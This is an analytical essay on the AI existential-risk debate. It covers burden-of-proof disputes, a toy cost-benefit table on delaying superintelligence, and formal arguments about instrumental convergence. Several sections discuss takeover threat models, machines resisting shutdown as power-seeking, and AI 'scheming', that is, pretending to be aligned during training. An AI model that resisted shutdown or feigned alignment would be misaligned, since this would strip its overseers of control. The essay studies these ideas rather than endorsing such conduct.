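The best-known dispute over the two rules began in March 2023, when the economist Tyler Cowen posted *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, reprinted by the Free Press as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Cowen wrote that when the printing press was new, people could not foresee what it would lead to. It made the scientific revolution possible and also printed the works of Lenin and Hitler, yet he thought anyone redoing history would take it "in a heartbeat". He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, treating every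 specific scenario as pretty unlikely, including the one in which everybody dies. He also warned that arguing about the subject makes people gloomier than they should be, because an explosion is easier to describe than the way a complicated future would fit together.

Cowen anticipated the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land. He answered that we were boarding one anyway, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending and nobody could opt out. For him, the only open question was whether we would gain anything from it.

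Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. MR is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it'll be fine. Alexander looked for a better argument in Cowen's essay and considered three candidates, testing them on the imagined case of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

The first argument was that hardly anything ever threatens to kill everyone, so we should start from a very low probability. But this depends on what we compare AI with. About a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have not killed us all, which suggests a risk of about 0 per cent. Alexander also counts about a dozen occasions on which a human ancestor gave rise to a cleverer species, and says that the newcomers wiped out their predecessors each time, which suggests a risk of about 100 per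 cent. The second argument was that death is only one of many possible outcomes. The aliens on the starship might be scientists or missionaries, or might want to buy some uranium and leave. But we can't give each of a hundred outcomes a 1 per cent chance just because we can list them, since the estimated risk would then fall whenever someone thought of another outcome. The last argument was that an unproved danger counts as zero, which Alexander simply denied.

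All this is convincing against anyone who infers safety from ignorance, but Alexander's own rule is weaker. He said that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50 per cent. Yet if a bloxor must be either greeblic, frumious or slithy, and you know nothing about any of them, each seems to deserve a third. The probability you assign from ignorance therefore depends on how you divide up the possibilities, which is the objection Alexander had just made to counting scenarios. His actual estimate for AI, 33 per cent, came from thinking about AI, so its support comes from his reasons, which Cowen could ask to see.

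In *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) said that he wouldn't board a plane with a 90 per cent chance of landing safely. If someone told him that everyone would have to board some plane eventually, he would work on airplane safety. He agreed with Cowen about nearly every earlier invention, and even about GPT-4, the best public model of the time. His main disagreement was about what counts as a specific scenario. In his view, something that is much more intelligent than us, much faster, easy to copy and pursuing goals would take control of the future, and most of the ways this could go are bad for us. He called this conclusion "robust" because a person can reject most of the details and still accept it. Similarly, someone who saw the first humans use fire could not have predicted the steam engine but might have guessed that humans would come to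 dominate the other animals.

This answers Cowen's point about specific scenarios, because "we lose control somehow" covers many of them. But it is a substantial claim about what intelligent machines would want and be able to do, and calling it the default doesn't establish it. Mowshowitz has taken on some of the burden of proof, as must anyone who wants to distinguish AI from a fictional threat like the Vogons.

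In an April post on Marginal Revolution (2023), Cowen asked for a refereed paper, preferably in a leading science journal, with a formal model showing that the risk was fairly high. He had asked GPT-4 and a number of well-informed people, and concluded that no such paper existed. If the chance of catastrophe were 99 per cent, or even 30, he thought somebody should be able to model how the pieces fit together, and people who believed the whole future was at stake should be obsessed with doing so. He had looked at Carlsmith's report, which reaches its estimate by multiplying the probabilities of its premises, and said it did not come close to meeting this standard. He also admitted that none of this showed the claims about extreme risk were wrong.

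Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, conceded that researchers should have written more formal papers, but he doubted that a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to show that power-seeking AI was a credible scientific hypothesis, and he expected most people who found it credible to agree that it needed urgent investigation, whether they put the risk at 10 per cent or 90. Ngo and Cowen were partly discussing different conclusions. Credibility can be enough to justify more research, but someone who claims that the chance of doom is 90 per cent should be able to explain how they got that number.

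A month later, on the podcast *EconTalk*, Cowen compared AI with COVID and climate change. He said that people could dislike the models of those two but could also test them against data, whereas for AI "there isn't a single model done". One reader of the forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* had built a small simulation in which AI systems became better aligned at first, then rapidly worse once their skill at deception exceeded people's ability to oversee them. The reader sent it to Cowen, and both agreed that it was cool but not evidence. Another reader thought that any mathematical model would be a "pretense of knowledge" while nobody knew which technology would lead to superintelligence or what it would want. *A basic economics-style model of AI existential risk* later reported that people worried about AI had basically ignored the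 challenge. Many of them probably suspected that a model with enough adjustable parts could be made to give any answer.

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour AIs over humans. Cowen responded on Marginal Revolution in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), asking for the kind of model biologists and economists routinely use. Ely and Szentes (2024) later provided something like it in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, and Cowen took it seriously. In their model, competing firms use AI to automate production, including the production of more AI. Some machines divert resources towards making machines like themselves, and these can displace the machines that do what people want. Competition keeps out the machines that divert resources if people can see perfectly what every machine is doing. Otherwise, the only stable outcome is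 one in which human consumption falls to catastrophic levels.

"We finally have a model of some of these claims", Cowen wrote of a draft in a Marginal Revolution post of the same name (2023). He suggested changes, such as allowing for rising costs that might stop the machines from multiplying, or letting people offer the machines a contract instead of just destroying any bad ones they found. He could now point to the assumptions he doubted, which is what he had said models were for. The model also showed how much depends on people being able to see what the machines are doing, which the comparison with gorillas could not. But it doesn't give the probability of catastrophe. Estimating that would require knowing how closely the real economy resembles the model, and the two sides would disagree about that much as they did before.

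By September 2026 Cowen was instead challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use, as Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* Yglesias replies that the investment advice he has had from such people was mostly optimistic, like "buy Nvidia", and paid off well. Cowen has also looked at insurers, which might be expected to suffer if AI were about to cause disasters. His *How are the market valuations for the U.S: insurers doing?* (2026) gives figures from an AI model showing that one fund of American insurance shares rose 12 per cent between 1 May and 3 September, while the market as a whole rose 7.3 per cent.

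Prices like these may provide some evidence about disasters that insurers would have to pay for, such as a wave of cyberattacks. They provide very little evidence about extinction, because nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die, and an investor who expects AI to make a fortune before it kills us still has good reason to buy the shares.

Cowen still has two good points. First, according to the episode summary in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023), he objects that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain. Uncertainty doesn't make AI safe, but it is a reason to ask for more evidence before banning it than before studying it. Second, a ban might not work. When a friend asked what could stop AI or significantly slow it down, Cowen answered "Not much", and in March 2026 he argued in The Free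 Press that America's enemies would not slow down even if America did. Mowshowitz had already replied that racing China might be less dangerous than the alternative but still not safe. He used invented numbers to argue that if the chance of everyone dying is 50 per cent when America builds the AI and 75 per cent when China does, people should at least admit the 50 per cent risk.

### The habit of ignoring speculative disasters

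Most people decide whether to worry about something without reading a model of it. Alexander proposed an explanation of how they decide in his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. In the review, published in Astral Codex Ten as *Book Review*, he complains that sceptics demand precise mathematical models of AI catastrophe but worry about AI eroding social trust without one. He thinks they actually reason that the danger would change everything if it were real, but that it isn't obviously real and changing everything would be inconvenient, so it must be false.

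Alexander admits that he does this too. Some people say that falling sperm counts will soon make natural conception impossible, that insects are dying off and the food chain will collapse, or that low birth rates will end civilisation. He has not fully read both sides of all these debates, and neither has anyone else. People who make these claims can argue, as people worried about AI do, that we can't easily be more than 90 per cent sure they are wrong, and that a 5 or 10 per cent risk would justify drastic action. In practice we shrug and wait for firmer evidence.

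The habit has often served us well. In the twentieth century many people, including prominent scientists, believed that overpopulation would soon cause mass starvation. Governments forcibly sterilised millions of people because of this belief, and Alexander points out that a truly serious global response would have been orders of magnitude worse. The mass starvation didn't happen, so those who had ignored the warnings were right, whether or not they could have refuted them.

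The same habit hurt us in early 2020. A very contagious virus had escaped every plausible attempt to contain it in China, but the media assured people elsewhere that a pandemic was "speculative" or that there was "no evidence" for it. When the virus reached the United States, people were unprepared and panicked.

COVID shows the danger of waiting for proof of a familiar kind of disaster, since pandemics had happened many times before and epidemiologists knew roughly how they spread. A disaster caused by superintelligence would be a new kind, and so far the warnings about it have more in common with the predictions about overpopulation, which also relied on extending a trend. Alexander thinks the response to those predictions was wrong because it was violent and illiberal, but he sees nothing wrong with having prepared.

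He concludes that a convincing case for AI risk might spend less time on why AI is improving or why alignment is hard, and more on why we shouldn't dismiss this risk the way we usually dismiss others. This suggestion is useful because it identifies what the short argument leaves out. Most of us already accept that a cleverer species might be dangerous, but we don't yet see why this worry deserves attention when we have ignored so many others.

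Alexander's own answer is that we invest too little in preventing apocalypses generally, and that a superintelligence far more capable than us would leave no chance to react afterwards. One could add that sperm counts are falling without anybody trying to lower them, whereas companies are building AI on purpose and could decide not to. Expert opinion also separates the two cases. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences, more than half of whom put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10 per cent or higher. However, being good at building AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects on the world.

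### Judging the argument by the company it keeps

Someone who can't assess an argument can still look at the people who make it. In a 2016 talk, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave reasons to doubt the argument that superintelligent AI is dangerous. He said, for example, that intelligence doesn't always win, since emus outmanoeuvred the Australian army when it tried to massacre them in the 1930s. But he also said that people who take superintelligence seriously come to believe that the fate of the universe depends on them, take up other strange ideas such as the theory that we live in a simulation, and begin to resemble a religious movement awaiting the end of the world. Many such movements have existed, and their predictions have almost always been wrong. Cegłowski worried too that the subject would distract people from the harm AI was already doing.

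MIRI's 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* answers his talk point by point, sorting it into eleven arguments about AI and eleven about the people who worry about it. A good objection should be harder to make against a true claim than a false one, but it argues that those in the second group, such as "you sound like a crank", work equally well against people who are right. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who dismissed the Wright brothers for that reason was wrong. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that his crops would save a billion lives, he would have sounded like a megalomaniac.

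This is right about how to settle the question, but it is less helpful to somebody who can't settle it. In 1903, a passenger who knew no physics would have been sensible to distrust a stranger who claimed to have a flying machine, because most such claims were wrong. If only specialists can judge the case for danger, everyone else has to rely on clues like the ones Cegłowski used. So it matters a good deal whether people can judge enough of the case by ordinary reasoning that they no longer need those clues.

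Such clues also go out of date quickly. In 2016 the case for danger sounded like the obsession of a small subculture. Ten years later Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls it a story that the AI industry has imposed on the rest of us. Alexander answers that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that the heads of those companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. Within a decade, people have distrusted the argument because it seemed too odd and because it seemed too convenient to the powerful, but a change in who supports it can't have made it less true.

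The 2017 reply also contains a short argument about the burden of proof. If the problem is easy, we lose very little by starting early, and if it is hard, we may lose a lot by starting late. This argument was persuasive when MIRI was asking for more research, which costs a few salaries. MIRI now asks governments to halt advanced AI development worldwide, so it can no longer say that we would lose very little.

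### A worked example

How much would we lose by waiting? The answer depends on three numbers as well as on how bad the catastrophe would be. Let *p* be the chance that building superintelligence now kills everyone, *q* the chance that a delay would prevent this if it were otherwise going to happen, *L* the loss if it does happen, and *C* the expected cost of the delay. On average, delay is worth it when

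*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the choice is between building now and waiting ten years. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. About 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in ten years. Imagine that a safe superintelligence would have saved one in five of them, so that waiting costs 120 million lives. These figures are made up, apart from the numbers of people, but they let us see what matters:

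| Chance of extinction if we build now (*p*) | Chance that delay prevents it (*q*) | Expected lives saved by waiting | Expected lives lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 160 million | 120 million | Wait |
| 10% | 10% | 80 million | 120 million | Build |
| 1% | 20% | 16 million | 120 million | Build |
| 1% | 100% | 80 million | 120 million | Build |
| 50% | 1% | 40 million | 120 million | Build |

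In this example, waiting is better only if *p* times *q* is above 1.5 per cent. In the last row, the builder has an even chance of killing everyone, but building is still better because waiting hardly helps. Cowen takes roughly this position about rivals who won't slow down. It is also why an argument about danger can't by itself justify a ban. If waiting let a more reckless country build the machine first, *q* could be negative.

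The values chosen for *L* and *C* matter as much as the probabilities. Someone who also counts the children who would never be born might make *L* twice as large, or a million times as large. Doubling it changes the second row from "build" to "wait". Someone who thinks a safe superintelligence would save nobody for its first ten years would set *C* near zero, and then almost any risk would justify waiting. The example also leaves out what people might learn in ten years about the machine's safety, which is a large part of the reason for waiting.

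### Numbers nobody can check

In their 2024 essay *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys, but there are no earlier superintelligences. Astronomers can work out much of the risk from asteroids using physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI catastrophe. That leaves personal judgement, and they argue that writing a guess as "10 per cent" makes it look like more than a guess.

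Relying on forecasters with good records doesn't solve this problem. When someone gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, we can check whether it rains on seven such days out of ten, but extinction happens at most once. Correct predictions about elections, however many, don't show that a person can tell a 1 per cent risk of extinction from a 0.01 per cent risk. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions, gave 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. In the example above, if delay had a 60 per cent chance of working, waiting would be the better choice at a 3 per cent risk, and building would be better at 0.38 per cent. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* adds that asking more experts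 doesn't help if they all share the same biases.

This objection succeeds against anyone who thinks a calculation can settle the matter, but it gives governments no other way to decide. Letting companies go ahead is also a decision, and it makes sense only if the risk is small enough, so officials who refuse to name a probability are still relying on one. Alexander made this complaint about Cowen's phrase "distant possibility", which might mean 1 per cent or 33. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the problem by favouring policies that are worth having whatever the probability, such as better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. That works well for cheap measures, but it doesn't help with the choice between building superintelligence and banning it, because the right choice depends on the risk.

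### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement that puts the burden of proof on the builders. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement is a single sentence and contains no estimate of the risk.

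Its signers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of modern AI, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Well over 100,000 people have signed. Such a mixed group could hardly have agreed on a theory of how AI would go wrong, but they didn't need one to support a rule about who must prove what.

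Cowen wants the people worried about superintelligent AI to convince scientists of the danger with a refereed paper, while the signatories want its builders to establish a scientific consensus that it is safe. Neither side could do this at present, so the outcome depends on which side we require to prove its case.

Critics focused on how anyone could ever lift the ban. Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI, asked how scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe before anyone had built it. He argued that if an approved institution had to build it first to find out, that institution would hold an alarming monopoly. Drug regulators avoid this problem because a new medicine can be tested on a few volunteers before they allow its sale. Researchers can test weaker AI systems in a similar way, but applying the signatories' rule requires knowing whether those tests reveal enough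 about a superintelligence, which is a technical question.

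## Does greater intelligence imply dangerous goals?

The short argument has a gap, because a superintelligence that could overpower us would not necessarily do so. Any anaesthetist could kill the patient on the table, but people still have operations because they have good reason to think that the anaesthetist doesn't want to.

The comparison with gorillas can't close this gap, because it doesn't tell us what a superintelligence would want. To get from "could" to "would", the argument usually relies on three claims instead:

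1. The machine would have goals.
2. Its goals would differ from ours.
3. Most such goals would give it a reason to gain power, at our expense if necessary.

None of these claims is that intelligence makes a machine hostile, and most people who fear superintelligence don't believe it does. They use the orthogonality thesis to rebut the hopeful reply that a machine clever enough to outwit us would also be wise enough to be good. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon defend something like this reply. They argue that a machine could threaten humanity only if it could reflect on its own goals, and that a machine able to do this would seek ethical coherence, so it might not keep a monstrous goal. Bales and colleagues answer that history offers examples of people who threatened huge numbers of others without such a change of heart. If they are right, greater intelligence wouldn't stop a machine from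 having bad goals, though it wouldn't cause them either.

### What "goal-directed" means

The first claim, in everyday words, is that a machine able to run a factory must be trying to achieve something. The technical version is that the machine would be a utility maximiser. Such a machine gives every possible outcome a score, called its utility, and always takes the action with the highest expected score (the average score of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability).

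Grace suspects that the case for danger switches between these two meanings. Companies have obvious reasons to build machines that are goal-directed in the everyday sense. But the argument that such machines would cause catastrophe seems to need the technical sense, because a maximiser has a reason to control anything that could raise its score. A person who wants everything to be red has no obvious quarrel with one who wants everything to be a cube, since everything could be a red cube. If both are maximisers, though, they are probably rivals, because either project might fail for lack of energy.

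Grace calls a system a "pseudo-agent" if it pushes towards a goal without maximising anything. A thermostat is a very weak one. At the other extreme, a machine might keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy the house reliably without looking for new ways to tidy houses, and nothing in it would push it to become more like a maximiser.

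Some people expect such a push anyway because of what they call coherence arguments, which say that a machine with inconsistent preferences will do worse by its own standards and so has a reason to repair them. Grace agrees that there is some pressure to do this but doubts that it reliably makes preferences consistent. Suppose a machine prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices that it is confused about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences will still be circular.

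Buyers may not want a maximiser either. If maximisers tend to cause damage whenever their instructions are slightly wrong, customers will notice small disasters long before a large one happens. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She doesn't claim that this settles the matter, since a company might still gain from a machine that is more single-minded than is good for everyone else.

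In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger (2023) tries to explain the danger without using the word "agent". He asks us to imagine all the possible plans that would succeed at some superhumanly hard task, such as running a fast copy of a human brain on a computer. He thinks a plan picked at random from these would very probably kill everyone if carried out, because plans work more often if they include steps to gather resources and remove threats, and humans are both. On this view, the plan is dangerous whether or not the machine that wrote it wants anything.

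This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the worry depends on machines having desires. But nobody picks plans at random, so Bensinger's argument also requires that current methods produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. That is a claim about machine learning, which a reader can't check by thinking about plans.

### How different is too different?

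It is hard to deny that a machine's goals would differ from ours in some way. Thorstad points out that a system which cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, a machine would have to care far too little about humans losing control of their future, or care so much about something else that a large enough amount of it would outweigh that loss. Thorstad thinks the usual evidence of misaligned goals, such as game-playing systems that learned to collect the wrong objects, comes nowhere near showing a difference this large.

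Grace similarly argues that people disagree about what is good, even after long reflection, so "human values" covers a range of goals. A future run by a machine with goals in that range might be no worse than one run by some other human. This casts doubt on Linch's premise that a slight difference in goals would be enough to make a machine dangerous.

Yudkowsky's best-known argument that small differences from human values are deadly is that those values have many parts and we need all of them. If we left out boredom, for example, a machine might fill the universe with one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that you could say the same of faces, because a face without a nose is far from normal. Yet image generators that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory can leave out the nose, and a programmer writing down human values from memory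 might leave out boredom, but modern developers don't specify faces or values from memory.

Her comparison works for a machine that tries to learn what we value and gets it slightly wrong. She concedes that it fails for a machine that works out what its trainers want and only pretends to want the same, because that machine's real goal could be almost anything. Only experiments on trained models can show how often machines pretend like this.

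### Power as a means

The third claim sounds the most like common sense. Whatever you want, power helps you get it. Bostrom goes a little further in his well-known statement of instrumental convergence. He says that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) rejects the inference that an agent is likely to pursue something because it would help achieve the agent's goals. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, since trying would take up most of his time and probably fail. A machine whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop new technology first, because that would delay the milk.

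Thorstad adds a third claim to Bostrom's two and gives them all names:

- **Goal Realization**: power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- **Goal Pursuit**: many intelligent agents would be likely to seek power.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit**: they would be likely to seek so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most of us want to be paid every month, very few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The case for catastrophe depends on the last claim on the list, but everyday reasoning mostly supports the first.

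People sometimes reply that a superintelligence could gain power with few drawbacks, so it would have less reason to hold back. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say the drawbacks would be small without assuming something about what the machine wants. This answer is only partly convincing, because a more capable machine would be less likely to fail, whatever it wanted, and the risk of failure is one of the main things that keeps ambitious people in check. But the original reply doesn't work against Thorstad's reason for not robbing a bank, which has nothing to do with getting caught.

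### A machine with four possible endings

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) try to replace the common-sense claim with a theorem. They describe the world as a set of situations, or states, with actions that lead from one to another. A goal gives each state a score, and the agent acts to collect the highest total score it can. They ask which actions would be best for most of the goals an agent could have.

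For example, suppose a machine can either accept shutdown, which leaves it off for ever, or stay on and choose one of three other permanent endings: making paperclips, proving theorems or tending gardens. If each of the four endings is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, accepting shutdown is best for a quarter of goals and staying on is best for three quarters. The machine is therefore likely to stay on, even though it has no fear of death.

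The general proof does not require us to begin by assuming that the endings are equally likely to be best. It goes roughly like this:

1. Draw the map of states and leave the goal blank.
2. Take any goal at all, for example one that gives the four endings scores of 10, 7, 4 and 1. There are 24 ways to deal these scores out among the endings. The 10 lands on shutdown in 6 of them and on another ending in the other 18.
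3. Take any deal in which shutdown comes out best and swap the scores of A and B. Staying on is now best. Every deal that favours shutdown has its own partner of this kind, so those deals can never be in the majority.
4. The same swap works whatever scores we start with. In this sense, "most" goals favour staying on.

Turner and colleagues also need a definition of power. They take it to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals:

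Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from state *s* onwards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent can't change it. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. If the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random score. The state just after the machine declines shutdown has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three, so staying on counts as seeking power.

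The same reasoning applies to much larger worlds. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a player who turns left into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who goes another way can reach thousands of other endings. Most ways of scoring the endings make it best not to turn left, although few of them resemble the real game's scoring.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems apply to an agent that always makes the best possible choice, in a world with a finite number of states, where it can see which state it is in. The main result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward over the very long run. An agent that cared only about the next moment would have no reason to keep its options open.

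Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that decision-makers choose perfectly. Their results cover any decision procedure that depends on the expected utility of outcomes, provided that changing a setting can direct it toward different outcomes. This brings the theory closer to real machines, but Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts power-seeking in trained systems only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on", and experiments are needed to find out how far they do.

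The theorems also give every rearrangement of a goal equal weight. Turner and colleagues admit that some are more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good goal. The proof also doesn't cover effects on other people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents", but they say that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power leads to disempowering others. In the small example, a machine that stays on to tend gardens avoids shutdown without hurting anyone.

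### Does the count predict anything?

After the 2024 paper on power-seeking theorems, Thorstad returned to them in 2026 with three challenges to Turner and colleagues' version. The first is that resisting shutdown doesn't show that a machine wants to take over. A machine that wants to take over will resist shutdown, but so might one that is trying to put itself in the best position to help humanity or save the whales.

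The next challenge replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the machine does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. If 100 such states replace shutdown in the small example, 100 of the 103 endings lie in Dreamland, and by the same count about 97 per cent of goals favour going there. Thorstad argues that defenders must either accept this result, in which case engineers can make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland, or say that a clever machine would see all those states as much the same, which means giving up the counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

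A defender could reply that the two cases are different. A machine that cares about the outside world has little reason to prefer one kind of sheep-counting to another, but paperclips, theorems and gardens are different results in the world. That reply seems reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend on what the machine cares about, and the theorem was supposed to work without that information.

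The remaining challenge is that most rearrangements of an agent's values can favour an outcome that could not easily have happened. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but his upbringing, not just luck, gave him the values he has. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. Similarly, most rearrangements of a machine's goal might favour resisting shutdown even though its training made none of them likely.

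This is the strongest of the three, and it limits the theorems to cases where we know almost nothing about how a machine got its goals. Thorstad also makes the positive claim that a superintelligence would need "far less than perfect" moral learning to conclude that removing itself is better than disempowering humanity. That claim needs evidence too, and someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis will say that a machine could reach this conclusion and still not care which is better.

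### More choices and less certainty

Gallow grants what Thorstad disputes. He supposes that we know nothing about the desires of a superintelligent agent called Sia and should treat them as a random draw, and he asks what she would choose. He assumes that our expectation of how much she likes a world is the same for every possible world, that she is as likely to like a world more than we expect as less, and that how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes the others.

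With only two options and no later decisions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, however different they are. Suppose we change the small example so that staying on still leads to paperclips, theorems or gardens, but the ending is picked by a die roll and she has no say in it. Her scores are random, so the average of those three is as likely to fall below her score for shutdown as above it, and she is as likely to accept shutdown as to refuse it. The three-quarters figure depended on her being able to choose among the endings later, which was the only reason staying on was useful to her.

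When Sia has three or more options, Gallow finds that she is biased towards those that leave less to chance. In one of his illustrations, she has a 38 per cent chance of picking the most predictable of three acts and a 29 per cent chance of picking the least predictable. She is also biased towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. She might even be less likely to choose a plan that makes her cleverer, since she can't predict what she would choose afterwards.

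One bias therefore favors plans for gaining power, because power opens up more choices and so there are more of these plans, while another works against them because they are less predictable. In a discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow wrote, "I've no idea which of these biases will win out."

He also lets Sia care about both the outcome and how she reaches it. If she loves calculating the digits of pi, she may not want to stop to turn humanity into computers, even if she could calculate more digits afterwards. Many formal models, including Turner and colleagues', leave this possibility out.

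Other philosophers have questioned different parts of the common-sense claim. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow had confirmed. Nate Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support the dangerous version of the thesis. Bales and colleagues object that Gallow's results depend on random desires as much as the theorems do. If real goals aren't random, his reassuring conclusion is no better supported than the alarming one.

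Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the idea. He defines an agent's power as the range of results it can bring about, including gambles such as a 60 per cent chance of one result and a 40 per cent chance of another. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its goals are random in roughly Turner's sense. If one position lets the agent do everything it could do from another, and something more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it. Survival and free information fit this pattern fairly well.

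But real choices nearly always open some doors and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every such pair of positions in a way that predicts what a random agent will do. His proof works with our four endings. In one position, the agent can strike out an ending and then gets one of the other three at random. In the other, it can raise the chance of one ending to a half, while the remaining three get a sixth each. Compare an agent that is easy to please, for whom three endings are worth 1 and one is worth 0, with an agent that is hard to please, for whom one is worth 1 and three are worth 0:

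| | Expected score if it can strike out one ending | Expected score if it can favour one ending |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent would choose the power to prevent the worst outcome and the second would choose the power to bring about the best, so no one can tell which position a machine would choose without knowing which kind of agent it is.

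Tarsney thinks this matters less if the machine has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most maximisers would have reason to seek such power unless they already expected to do very well without it or had to give up a great deal to get it. If machines instead operate in a world like ours, where even the strongest can't hope to control everything, the fact that power is useful may not help us much in predicting how they will behave.

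So whether a superintelligence would overpower us depends partly on whether it could. The more completely it could, the less the prediction depends on its particular goals. This helps the short argument if a superintelligence would face no serious rivals, but whether it would face any is a question about computing, industry and politics that the comparison with gorillas couldn't answer.

Even then, an agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so meek that they accept any topping one of them suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open whether the goals of real machines would be anything like random, and says that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence seeks power "would be more than enough to worry about".

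### Counting bad goals

A simpler argument, which requires no theorems, is that only a tiny fraction of the vast number of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a trained machine's goals will almost certainly not be among them. People find this counting argument persuasive because it resembles ordinary reasoning about lotteries.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize a version of the counting argument from Carlsmith's work on "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. According to this argument, many different goals would give an AI a motive to scheme, but only a few specific goals would make it value good behavior for its own sake, so we should expect training to produce schemers.

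They reply that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, which learn from examples. Far more possible networks memorise their examples and get everything else wrong than learn the real pattern, so by that reasoning training should almost always produce networks that only memorise. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of ways to answer those 992 correctly and the rest arbitrarily has more than 430 million digits. Hardly any of those ways amount to addition, yet networks trained like this learn to add numbers they have never seen.

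The useless networks do exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced some by rewarding networks for failing on new examples, and found them close to the good networks that ordinary training reaches. In their illustration, training passed by these bad solutions and arrived at a network that was right 98.5 per cent of the time on new cases. Training clearly doesn't choose at random among the networks that fit the examples.

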